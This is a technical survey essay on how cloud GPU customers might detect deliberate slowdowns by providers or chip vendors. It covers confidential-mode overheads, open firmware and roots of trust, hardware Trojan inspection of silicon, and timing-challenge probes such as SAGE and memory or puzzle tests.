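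*AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) measures computation by counting instructions, without using a clock. It takes programs in WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, and inserts code that keeps a running count, with slower instructions adding more than faster ones. The accounting slowed programs by at most 10%. The same job with the same input produces the same count on every machine, so customers can compare providers' prices fairly. However, the count can't reveal a slowdown, because it is the same whether the job takes a second or a day. The design also explicitly excludes denial of service.

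Metering is still a side issue in this field. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) uses a similar combination of a TEE and WebAssembly to protect parties sharing a virtual machine from each other, but it doesn't meter resources.

Clocks have improved since the SGX designs. Alder and colleagues asked for a cycle counter that the host couldn't falsify, and newer confidential virtual machines have one. AMD's Secure TSC and Intel's TDX both stop the hypervisor from altering the counter that the virtual machine reads, so software inside can look for jumps that suggest the host paused it.

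GPUs don't seem to have an equivalent, but a GPU could use its attestation key to sign a count of its busy cycles in each report. The customer would request one report at the start of a job and another at the end, each with a new random number, and time the interval on their own clock. Dividing the increase in busy cycles by the elapsed time would give the GPU's average rate of busy cycles. A low rate could mean that the provider had starved the job or that the customer's own program was at fault. The provider couldn't hide starvation by falsifying the count, but the GPU vendor could, because its firmware would do the counting.

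### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

Confidential mode slows jobs somewhat even when everyone behaves honestly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each workload with the mode on and off, using the same disks and GPUs in a server with eight B200s and Intel CPUs. Both work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they also published the unfavourable results.

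| Workload | Approximate slowdown |
| --- | --- |
| Language model on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Large language model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, with short answers | 14% |
| Language model on one GPU, with standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

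In confidential mode, arithmetic ran at almost full speed. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU came from sending it commands, which took 15.7 microseconds each instead of 3.45. A language model can need about 180 commands for each step in writing its answer, so the delays add up to several milliseconds per step. Programs can avoid most of this delay by recording a step's commands in advance and submitting them as one. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long with separate commands but only 1.04 times as long with a single recorded one.

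Jobs on several GPUs slow down further because Blackwell encrypts the traffic between them. For one common kind of exchange among four GPUs, throughput fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a drop of 16%, although the paper gives it as 10%. Training exchanges a lot of data between GPUs, and software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting it.

These overheads could hide a deliberate slowdown. A customer who expects confidential training to run 13% slower, and finds that it runs 18% slower, can't easily tell what caused the extra five percentage points. Utilisation and power readings may not help either. With standard software, confidential mode left the GPU waiting between steps, and in one test utilisation fell from 74% to 57% and power draw from 687 to 543 watts. A provider that held back commands from the GPU would presumably produce much the same pattern.

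In one early run, Asad and Grunseid measured a 16% performance loss from confidential mode on a workload where the true loss was 2%. Programs from earlier tests had left the GPU showing 100% utilisation but working more slowly, and a restart fixed the problem. Even clean single runs of the large language model varied by about two percentage points, so they had to repeat the main test several times to get a firm figure. They also controlled the server and could turn confidential mode off for comparison, which a cloud customer often can't do on the same machine.

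Confidential mode also removes some of the tools a customer would normally use to investigate. NVIDIA disables CUDA's event timers and detailed profiling of GPU programs in this mode because precise timings could leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid instead relied on overall throughput or on a timer register inside the GPU. That register is part of the chip under suspicion, so a customer who doesn't trust the vendor has to time the job from outside.

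## Open designs and the inspection of finished chips

If a vendor published the source of its firmware, customers could search the code behind an attested hash for a rule that slows certain jobs. They would still have to establish that the chip runs a binary made from that source, and that its circuits work as designed. An open accelerator therefore needs four things:

| Requirement | What could happen without it |
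| --- | --- |
| Readable source for the firmware and the circuits | The vendor could include a slowdown that no outsider can read |
| A reproducible build, by which anyone can turn the source into the identical binary | The vendor could publish clean source and ship a binary made from other code |
| Proof that the device loaded that binary | The provider could run a different release from the one that people checked |
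| Proof that the silicon matches the published design | Someone at the factory could add a circuit that isn't in the design |

To make a build reproducible, as Huawei struggled to do, developers fix the version of every tool and remove anything that varies between machines, such as the build date. Several people can then compile the source independently and compare hashes. If an attacker had tampered with one of their machines, the hash from that machine would probably differ from the rest. The vendor usually adds its signature after the build, so the comparison has to exclude it.

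Nobody can rebuild a chip at home, so comparing silicon with its design takes physical inspection.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

The most developed open designs are for roots of trust, which are small compared with an accelerator. Caliptra, one such root of trust, is designed to be built into larger data-centre chips, including GPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and make its technical decisions. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the project's circuit design and firmware are open source, and reviewers have audited both under the SAFE scheme.

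At startup, Caliptra creates the keys that identify the chip. The chip's own root of trust starts at the same time and sends Caliptra hashes of other code, which Caliptra can include in a signed report. A customer can read the code that signs the report, but must also trust the component that sent the hashes. Version 2 reduces this problem by adding a small microcontroller for chip-specific tasks, whose firmware Caliptra itself loads.

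The company that builds Caliptra into a chip supplies the memory, the fuses and the source of random noise, as well as the rest of the chip, and all of these can be closed. An NVIDIA GPU with Caliptra could still run the same closed GSP firmware, and Caliptra would report the firmware's hash correctly.

CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the Caliptra circuit design in October 2025, and engineers were due to present parts of version 2.2 a year later. The chip company Axiado has integrated Caliptra into the design of its TCU, a security chip for servers, where Caliptra checks another component's firmware before it runs. There appears to be no public confirmation that any AI accelerator on sale contains Caliptra.

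OpenTitan is further along. Nuvoton makes its main version, which is a complete security chip. In *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026), Google announced that the chip was shipping in Chromebooks and that it expected the chip to reach its data centres later that year. lowRISC, the non-profit that looks after the project, reports in *OpenTitan* that several Google products and services use the chip. The chip designer Rivos has announced that its server processors will use a version of OpenTitan that fits inside a larger chip.

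Nuvoton's OpenTitan chips aren't on the open market, although Google says anyone can buy an OpenTitan chip from a commercial partner or have one made. A company making its own needs several closed parts. lowRISC lists analogue circuits such as the entropy source, the foundry's memory and power circuits, and software from the chip vendor. lowRISC's launch announcement, *Announcing OpenTitan, the First Transparent Silicon Root of Trust*, described virtually everything as open up to the "foundry boundary". An outsider can therefore read the logic that checks a signature, but not the circuit that supplies randomness for new keys. A weak entropy source could make those keys guessable, even if all the public code were correct.

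Openness has made OpenTitan easier to test. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how the German laboratory exposed the silicon and attacked it with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. The laboratory also tried to extract keys through side channels, which are physical effects, such as power use, that can leak information. It worked with Google and lowRISC, and its public summary lists the parts it attacked but not the individual weaknesses it found. However, the tests are open source, so a laboratory with no ties to Google can repeat them.

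### Tenstorrent's firmware and Apple's public log

For a customer with a slow job, the firmware that manages clocks, memory and connections matters more than the root of trust. Tenstorrent publishes much of this code for its accelerators. Outsiders learned from its release notes about the cut from 140 cores to 120 and the kernel throttler. The notes for version 19.12 also link to a full comparison with the previous version's code, so a reader can look for any changes that Tenstorrent left out of the summary.

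It is less clear how much of the firmware comes with source. The same notes list an update to the firmware of the Ethernet processors, which connect chips to each other, but don't indicate whether its source is public. This firmware can affect a job's speed, since the update added alternative link speeds and changed how a chip recovers a failing connection. The notes also don't describe a reproducible build or a way for a remote customer to confirm which release a card is running. A customer renting the card has to trust the provider, although an owner can at least install the firmware themselves.

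Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the software image of each production release for researchers to examine and records its hash in a public log. A user's device sends requests only to servers that can attest to running software in the log. Apple has published source code for only some of the security components, so researchers have to reverse-engineer the rest and can't rebuild a whole image from source.

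The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but can't remove or change old ones without detection. Such logs usually combine the hashes of all their entries, in pairs and then pairs of pairs, into one final hash. Anyone who saved an earlier final hash can check that the log still contains everything it did then. Apple therefore can't quietly run special software for one user, because the user's device would reject software that wasn't in the log, and researchers could find any version that was. But the log records only which software runs, not how much server time each request gets.

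The service also depends on keys inside Apple's chips. *ZTEE*, by Flashbots, a research company that works on cryptocurrency systems, distinguishes two ways to give a chip its secret key. The manufacturer can generate the key elsewhere and write it into the chip, but it could then keep a copy and forge attestation reports. The chip can instead generate the key from its own electrical noise and store it by burning fuses. Flashbots gives the Secure Enclave, the security processor in Apple's chips, as an example of storing keys in fuses.

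Server firmware may get a similar log. Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense have proposed one for the firmware of management controllers, according to the advance programme of an industry summit in October 2026 (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). This firmware normally ships as one large signed image. Under the proposal, each package inside the image would have its own entry in a public log, and a server could prove that it had started with a particular package. An auditor who had approved the power-management package could then skip it in the next release if its hash had not changed.

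### From a design to silicon

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Most companies that design AI chips send the design to a separate manufacturer, called a foundry, and someone could alter it there or on the way.

Chip designers write code that describes how data moves between the chip's storage cells and how it changes on the way. Software turns this code into a network of standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as a logic gate or a one-bit store. It then arranges the cells in a layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. The foundry makes masks from the layout and uses them to print each layer onto silicon. Anyone who can edit the layout file can add cells in empty spaces or swap one cell for another.

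Chip layouts that leave fewer openings can make hardware Trojans harder to insert, but apparently not impossible. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to secure layouts for a 7 nm process, while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

An inspector can look for a Trojan by comparing the finished chip with its layout. This comparison can expose a dishonest foundry but not a dishonest vendor. If NVIDIA put a throttle in its own design, the chip would still match the layout. To find the throttle, someone outside NVIDIA would have to read the design as well.

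Layouts are even harder to publish than source code. Designers need the foundry's design kit, which describes its cells and manufacturing rules, to draw one. Foundries keep these kits confidential, and their agreements usually prevent customers from publishing layouts made with them. According to Flashbots, the most advanced process with an open kit was 130 nm. Making the same chip at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can cost 20 times as much, and power use or speed can be five to ten times worse. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU uses a 3 nm process, so the gap is even larger, and nobody could build a competitive accelerator with a fully public layout today.

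### Comparing real chips with their layouts

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this comparison works on real chips from four manufacturing generations. The chips already existed, so the researchers couldn't put Trojans in them. Instead, one team changed the layouts in the design files, which produced the same kind of mismatch, as innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Another team, which didn't know where the changes were, tried to find them.

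The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layer, which contains the cells. They took thousands of images of it with an electron microscope and joined them together. Software then searched for cells where the layout had only filler, and compared each working cell with a reference image of its type.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
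| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, which also had the most false alarms. Across the four chips there were 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to look at each one. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. Puschner and colleagues suggested that a better microscope and better software would improve the results.

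Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same images to test whether the misses came from poor image quality or from the cells themselves. They looked at vias, the vertical connections between a chip's layers, which appear as bright dots in the images. They aligned 50 examples of each cell type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then scored each pair of cell types by the share of their vias that matched. If two cells had 16 vias in total and 12 matched, they would score 0.75. A score of 1 meant the method couldn't tell the cells apart.

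Their software found every replaced cell in the original test, including the three the earlier software had missed. But they also found seven pairs of cells with different functions and a score of 1 (five at 28 nm and one each at 90 nm and 40 nm). Many of the most similar pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes on its input unchanged, and an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0. Puschner and colleagues had chosen their replacements at random, so their test provided little evidence about an attacker who deliberately picked look-alikes.

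Dorschel and colleagues conclude that this vulnerability depends largely on the cell library and gets worse in smaller process generations. The second conclusion is less well supported. The 28 nm library was clearly the worst, but the 40 nm library had fewer very similar pairs than either of the two older ones, and four libraries are too few to establish a trend.

To show what an attacker could do, the researchers altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read secret keys or bypass secure boot. They simulated the altered processors instead of manufacturing them, and used the existing images to work out how the cells would look. This Trojan would be easy to notice in use, because programs would succeed at forbidden operations.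 A Trojan that waited for a trigger would require changing many more cells.

A slowdown could perhaps be simpler. At 40 nm, the two indistinguishable cells were one that supplies a constant 1 and one that supplies a constant 0. Designers can use such cells to fix an option permanently on or off. If designers had disabled a chip's throttle this way, swapping one cell could turn it on, and the chip would look the same in the picture.

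Designers can defend against these swaps by leaving look-alike cells out of the chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to make the chip only slightly larger or slower. Customers can't add the protection later, so they would have to ask for it before the vendor finishes the design.

### Infrared light and electrical tests

Removing the back of a chip destroys it. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the hardware developer Andrew Huang (2023) proposed a way to look inside a chip that is already on a circuit board. Silicon is nearly opaque to visible light but becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm. Ordinary camera sensors can detect some of this infrared light without the filter that normally blocks it. Huang shone infrared LEDs through the back of a chip and photographed the light reflected by the lowest metal layer. The image is about a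 hundred times fainter than in visible light, but a bright lamp and an exposure of a few seconds make up for that.

The equipment is cheap but produces coarse images. In one image each pixel covered 1.67 microns, while a typical logic gate in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 microns tall. Inspectors can use the method to count a chip's memory blocks and check their size to within a few rows or columns, but not to see whether a gate has been swapped.

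It could probably show something as large as Ma and Forzani's cache throttles, which need at least 5,000 flip-flops. Even at half a square micron each, the flip-flops would cover a square 50 microns wide, or about 30 pixels in that image. An inspector would still need a trustworthy picture of the same chip without the throttle, and a designer could scatter the flip-flops among other circuits. Triggers are smaller. Flashbots estimates that recognising one 64-bit number takes more than 100 logic gates, which may be large enough to see on an older chip but would take up far less room on a 3 nm chip.

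Electrical tests can cover some of the details that the camera misses. Many chips have scan chains, built-in wiring through which a tester can load chosen values into the chip's storage cells, run the circuit for a step and read the result. A Trojan could evade such a test with extra circuitry that supplies the expected answers. Huang proposes a test that would force this extra circuitry to be large enough to show up in infrared images. The test would mix data from the chip's normal operation into a checksum, so a Trojan faking the checksum would have to store that data too. He roughly estimates that a few bits of extra storage would be enough to change the reflected light at 28 nm, but smaller processes would need more.

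Flashbots suggests a similar check on timing. If an operation should always take a known number of clock cycles, a small circuit could count them and report an error when the number is wrong. Inspectors could confirm from an infrared image that this circuit is intact. The check might work for a GPU's arithmetic but would work less well for memory, because the time to fetch data depends on where the data is and what else is using the memory.

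Some Trojans change only the doping, the traces of other elements that give each transistor its electrical properties. Huang writes that most inspection methods, including electron microscopy, can't detect such changes. Dorschel and colleagues note that special microscope techniques can reveal them, but they expect these techniques to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip.

### Batches, large chips and stacked memory

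Destructive inspection leaves a chip unusable, so the result is useful only as evidence about the other chips in the batch. The strength of that evidence depends on where the attacker made the change. If someone altered the masks, every chip made from them has the Trojan, and one good inspection could find it. If the attacker had a few altered chips made separately and mixed them in, a small random sample would probably miss them. For example, if eight chips in a batch of 10,000 were altered, enough for one server, an inspector who destroyed 50 at random would have about a 4% chance of including an altered one. To be 95% confident of finding an altered chip when one in a thousand is altered, the inspector would have to destroy about 3,000 chips from a very large batch.

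Destructive inspection also produces weak evidence. Flashbots points out that an inspector can't easily prove afterwards which chip a set of pictures came from, so a dishonest inspector could frame a manufacturer. High-energy X-rays can image transistors without destroying the chip, but producing them requires a particle accelerator the size of a building. The owner would have to send the chip there and trust everyone who handled it on the way back.

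AI accelerators are also much larger than the chips in these experiments. Puschner and colleagues imaged an area of 0.96 mm² on their 28 nm chip, while the H100's main chip measures 814 mm². At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a single layer. Sharper images would take longer. A table in the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives almost 31 days for a chip 1.5 mm square at the finest setting, which requires 5,625 images. Several microscopes could share the work, but the H100 also has much smaller features than a 28 nm chip.

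Newer packages contain more chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, a Rubin GPU has two main chips, with 336 billion transistors in total, and 288 GB of stacked memory. Each memory stack has several thin chips on top of a base chip that connects them to the GPU. Infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, so a camera above the stack would capture little beyond the first layer of wiring and would miss a circuit in the base chip that delayed data. An inspector could grind through the stack layer by layer, but would need the memory maker's layouts as well as NVIDIA's.

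Infrared inspection also requires access to the back of the chip. Many high-performance packages leave it exposed under the cooler, so an owner could remove the cooler from a few accelerators and photograph their main chips. A customer who rents accelerators in the cloud would have to rely on the provider or an outside inspector.

### Counterfeit and altered parts

A buyer may also receive a mislabelled part. Osborne reports that counterfeit chips have been entering global distribution channels. After Huang traced a faulty batch of products to their memory cards, he dissolved the packaging of several cards sold under the same brand and capacity. He found very different chips inside, and suspected that some came from "ghost runs", production that the brand owner hadn't authorised.

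These cases are easier to catch than a Trojan. A fake GPU without a genuine identity key would fail attestation, and even a coarse infrared image could show that a chip has the wrong layout. Huang hopes that hardware developers will build a shared database of what chips should look like, which could also reveal when a vendor changes a chip without announcing it. Attestation would help less against an attacker who kept the genuine GPU but altered other parts of the board, such as its power supply.

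### Can open source settle trust in hardware?

Some engineers argue that publishing a design does little to make hardware trustworthy, because buyers can't use even a perfect design to confirm that the chip they received matches it. Someone who downloads a program can compute its hash just before running it. But a chip may pass through as many as ten companies between the foundry and the buyer, by Flashbots' count, and most of them handle it after any check at the factory.

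The argument is right about what openness can prove, but inspectors need a reference to compare a chip against. Huang's method assumes that users can't trust vendors, and he considers it most effective with open designs because an inspector looking at a closed chip doesn't know what should be there. He doesn't propose inspecting every chip this way. The method suits small chips that need high assurance, such as roots of trust, better than a GPU with billions of transistors.

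There are also ways to check a chip without publishing its layout. Flashbots suggests that a foundry could show the layout and design kit to a few inspectors, who would confirm that the layout follows from the public design and matches pictures of a finished chip. Other people could then compare their own chips with those pictures. But the foundry would choose the inspectors, and a foundry that wants to keep its layouts secret may not want detailed pictures of its chips published either. Flashbots also proposes assigning chips at random, first to inspectors and then to buyers, so that nobody could send an altered chip to a particular customer. A cloud provider buying tens of thousands of GPUs could do part of this itself by assigning machines to customers at random.

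The objection is weaker for silent deprioritisation than for stolen keys. A foundry employee could steal keys by changing only a few cells, but slowing a particular customer's jobs would also require a circuit that could recognise them, and the employee would have little to gain. The vendor and the provider have more plausible motives, and neither needs to alter the silicon. If a vendor published the firmware that controls clocks, memory and scheduling, with a reproducible build and an attested hash, customers could rule out a slowdown in that code without anyone inspecting the chip. The vendor wouldn't need the foundry's permission and could keep its circuit designs secret.

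## Timing challenges that do not rely on the chip's own reports

Even with open firmware and an unaltered chip, a cloud provider can slow a job down, and most of the readings that could reveal this come from the chip or its host. In a timing challenge, the customer, or someone acting for them, sends the GPU a computation that needs all of some resource, such as its arithmetic units or its memory, and times the answer with their own clock. If a correct answer arrives late, the GPU was probably running slowly or doing other work at the same time.

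Each timing challenge needs a new input, or the provider could compute the answer in advance. The challenger must be able to check the answer and know how long a healthy GPU takes to produce it. There must also be no quicker way to get the answer, because a provider could use the time saved to hide a slowdown.

### SAGE's half-second check

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, developed a challenge of this kind for NVIDIA's A100. They built on two earlier systems for ordinary processors, SWATT and Pioneer, which used timing to detect altered code. SAGE's purpose is similar. It should assure a customer that their program runs unaltered on the GPU, even if an attacker controls the host's operating system. A program called the verifier does the timing from an SGX enclave on the same machine. The check has five steps:

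1. The verifier copies a small program, the verification function, into the GPU's memory and fills the space after it with pseudo-random data.
2. It sends a random number to each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors and starts timing.
3. About 221,000 threads use these numbers to start computing checksums. In each round, a thread reads a pseudo-randomly chosen piece of that memory, which includes the function's own code, and adds it to its checksum. The read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, and the thread fills the wait with shifts and additions that also affect the result.
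4. The GPU combines all the checksums into one and returns it.
5. The verifier computes the same checksum itself. It accepts the GPU if the answer is correct and arrived in time.

An attacker who altered the function would have to redirect every read of an altered location to a clean copy, which takes extra instructions. The GPU has almost no spare capacity to run them, because the function keeps it at 99% of its peak. To reach that level, Ivanov and colleagues had to work out NVIDIA's undocumented instruction format and write the machine code themselves.

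The check took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. The researchers set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, which a GPU running the unmodified check should exceed about once in 200 runs. They then added one no-op instruction to the 428 instructions in the loop. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit.

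This precision would also make SAGE sensitive to small slowdowns. A GPU running 1% slow would take about 0.499 seconds and almost always fail. But the customer must set the time limit using a GPU they know is healthy. If they use one that is always slow, the test won't detect that slowdown.

The 0.2-millisecond margin comes from a version of SAGE that lacks one of its defences. An attacker could run an altered function while pointing its reads at an intact copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, a second version rewrites one of its own instructions in every round, based on the current checksum. The A100 offers no direct way to reload a changed instruction, so the function must be large enough to overflow the instruction cache. It then reaches only 75% of the GPU's peak, which leaves unused capacity that an attacker could exploit. A third version restores full use of the GPU, but the CPU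 needed 8 to 39 minutes to compute the expected answer.

SAGE also makes strong assumptions about the machine. The verifier needs the GPU's exact model, number of cores and clock speed, as well as a trustworthy clock, which SGX enclaves lack. SAGE trusts the GPU's firmware and assumes that no attacker can use undocumented features of the GPU. A preprint by Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) listed only the CPU's firmware as trusted. The published version is more realistic, since firmware that controls the clock and the scheduler could interfere with any program on the GPU. But trusting the GPU's firmware means that SAGE isn't designed to catch a slowdown that the vendor wrote into it.

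After a successful check, SAGE's verification function starts the customer's program itself, so an attacker can't substitute another one. SAGE doesn't time that program, so it wouldn't detect a slowdown that began after the check.

Later researchers have mostly treated SAGE as a check on code rather than speed. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes it as a complement to hardware TEEs. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, point out in *WarpGuard* that SAGE checks a program when it loads and guarantees little about what happens afterwards, so an attacker could still hijack the running program, for example through a buffer overflow. Their system records the path a program takes while it runs, but it trusts the operating system and NVIDIA's driver. Neither paper repeats SAGE's timing tests on a newer GPU.

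### Four probes that trust neither host nor GPU

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to detect, without trusted software on the machine, whether a GPU's owner is secretly running AI models. A customer who rents a GPU worries instead that someone else is using it, but in both cases the other work delays the GPU's answer to a timing challenge. The researchers also suggest using their probes to check whether a provider delivers the service it promised.

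The first probe is a hash puzzle like those in cryptocurrency mining. The GPU tries one input after another until it finds one whose hash is below a target. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that changing the target changes how much work each solution represents. Monfared and colleagues used Argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory, so the puzzle occupies memory as well as cores.

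The second probe is a verifiable delay function, a calculation that extra cores can't speed up. The GPU starts with a number *g* and squares it *T* times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N*:

*y* = *g*^(2^*T*) mod *N*

Each squaring needs the result of the one before. Anyone who knows the prime factors of *N* can take a shortcut, so the factors must stay secret. The GPU also returns a short proof that lets the challenger check *y* without repeating all the squarings. To use the GPU's full capacity, the researchers ran many of these calculations in parallel.

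The third is a puzzle for the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices and do most of the arithmetic in AI. The GPU derives two large matrices from a seed, multiplies them and hashes the product, repeating this with new matrices until a hash is below the target. The challenger checks the winning product *C* = *AB* by choosing a random vector *r* and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices again. A wrong product passes each comparison at most half the time. Monfared and colleagues used five comparisons, and a wrong product passes all five at most about 3% of the time.

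They tested these three probes with and without a language model running on the same GPU:

| Probe | GPU | Average time alone | Beside TinyLlama (2 GB) | Beside Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash puzzle | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s |
| Repeated squaring | T4 | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s |
| Matrix puzzle | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s |

A model that uses more memory doesn't always cause more delay. A 12 GB version of Llama 2 raised the squaring time only to 6.0 seconds, less than TinyLlama did. The models differ in how much they use the tensor cores, which the squaring probe doesn't need. A probe detects competition only for the parts of the chip it uses, so a customer would need more than one kind of probe.

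The fourth probe tests memory. The challenger fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data. It then sends fresh random numbers at unpredictable times, and the GPU must promptly return a hash that depends on both the numbers and the data. If the data is no longer in its memory, the GPU has to fetch it from the host, which took over 350 milliseconds longer in the tests. Small language models fitted beside the data, but one that needed 48 GB did not, and the delay revealed it.

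The first three probes have to run continuously. In ten-minute tests alongside language models, they increased the GPU's power draw, took up memory and noticeably slowed the models. The memory probe ran only about once a minute and had almost no effect on power or speed, but it held its 60 GB throughout. Occupying that memory suits an inspector who wants to keep a GPU from running large models. A customer would probably use the probe only before starting a job, to confirm that all the memory is there.

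The matrix puzzle needs more work. Multiplying two of its 32,768 × 32,768 matrices takes about 70 trillion operations, or at least 0.07 seconds on an H100. At the difficulty tested, the GPU should need 1,024 products on average, which would take over a minute, but the reported average was 2.3 seconds. The researchers presumably ran an easier puzzle than the one they describe.

Rounding creates another problem. Tensor cores normally round their results, so the challenger has to accept a product that is slightly wrong. A cheat could compute one product and keep changing its last digits until the hash fell below the target, without multiplying any more matrices. Exact arithmetic, which Monfared and colleagues mention as an option, would prevent this but might not use the tensor cores in the same way.

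Monfared and colleagues intend the four probes as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs". They don't report how often any probe would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

### Turning times into a verdict

Under their basic decision rule, the challenger sets a required rate, λ_min, in rounds per second. It times every round, subtracts an allowance for network delay and takes the average. The GPU passes if the average is no more than 1/λ_min. For example, if the challenger requires one round every five seconds, the average must be five seconds or less.

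This rule makes no allowance for random variation, so a GPU that works at exactly the required rate will fail about half the time. The rule also averages only valid answers, so a provider could leave out its slow rounds without penalty. A challenger should count a missing or wrong answer as a failure.

An appendix gives a better test for the hash puzzle, whose solution times vary enormously because finding a solution is a matter of luck. For *n* puzzles with a total time *S*, the GPU passes if

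*S* ≤ χ²(2*n*, 1 − α) / (2λ_min) + *n**t*₀

*t*₀ is the network allowance, and α is the share of just-compliant GPUs that the challenger is willing to fail. The χ² term, taken from a standard statistical table, allows for luck. With α at 5% and 20 puzzles, about the fewest Monfared and colleagues recommend, a GPU passes if its average time is up to 39% above the expected time. A GPU running 5% slow would fail only about 8% of the time. To catch it 95% of the time, the challenger would need about 4,100 puzzles, which would take a T4 about 21 hours.

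Repeated squaring is much better at detecting small slowdowns because the time it takes doesn't depend on luck. One series of 100 runs averaged 5.216 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. A GPU running 5% slow would take about 0.27 seconds longer, or 15 standard deviations, so a single run would be enough to detect it.

### How many probes a customer needs

A slowdown may also come and go. If a GPU is slow for a fraction *f* of the time, and every probe that lands in a slow period reveals it, then *n* probes at random times catch it with probability

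1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a GPU is slow 5% of the time, 60 probes have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching it slow at least once. If it is slow only 1% of the time, the customer needs about 300 probes for the same chance. Sixty of SAGE's checks would use about 30 seconds of GPU time, and 60 squaring probes would use about five minutes.

At SAGE's false-alarm rate of 0.5% per check, a GPU that has not been slowed has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 60 checks. If the customer waited for two failures before complaining, the chance of a false accusation would fall to about 4%, but the chance of catching the slow GPU would also fall, from 95% to 81%.

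The formula works only if the provider can't predict the probes. For the memory probe, Monfared and colleagues waited a uniformly random time of up to two minutes between challenges, and saw no practical advantage in other distributions. But a provider could exploit uniform waits by slowing a GPU only for the three seconds after each probe. The GPU would be slow about 5% of the time, yet the next probe would land in those three seconds only 2.5% of the time. Sixty probes would catch the slowdown with a probability of 78% instead of 95%. Exponentially distributed waits avoid this problem because the next probe is equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was.

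### Faster hardware and network delay

A provider could also pass the challenge to a faster GPU. If one machine has several GPUs, SAGE checks them in order, starting with the most powerful, and keeps control of each one it has checked. For GPUs elsewhere, it relies on the network to delay the answer. But SAGE's time limit allows a margin of 2.3 milliseconds above the average, and a message can usually cross a data centre and return in less than one. A newer GPU would also compute the answer faster. Ivanov and colleagues suggest shortening the check until the network delay is larger than the margin.

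Monfared and colleagues use rounding to identify the model of GPU. Different models round numbers in slightly different ways, and the memory probe can include this pattern in its calculation. Another GPU of the same model would still pass, which the researchers accept, but this would let a provider keep one healthy H100 to answer challenges on behalf of many slow ones.

To prevent this, a customer would have to recognise the individual chip. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) timed how long each multiprocessor on a rented GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. The pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load, and it distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 every time. But those are different products, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for evidence that two chips of the same model can be told apart. Their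 probe also uses the GPU's own clock counter. A provider that could alter the probe's output might record a healthy chip's pattern and replay it later.

Better software can have the same effect as faster hardware. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) presents matrix multiplication programs that beat the best results from NVIDIA's library by about 5% on a B200 and 6.6% on an H100. If a customer had timed their matrix probe with NVIDIA's library, a provider could substitute the faster program, run the H100 about 6% slow and still answer on time. Lindenmeier and colleagues note that NVIDIA's software doesn't check whether the program it sends to the GPU is the intended one, so it wouldn't prevent the swap. *FalconGEMM* (2026) uses methods that need fewer operations, so even the hardware's theoretical peak isn't a safe basis for a time limit.

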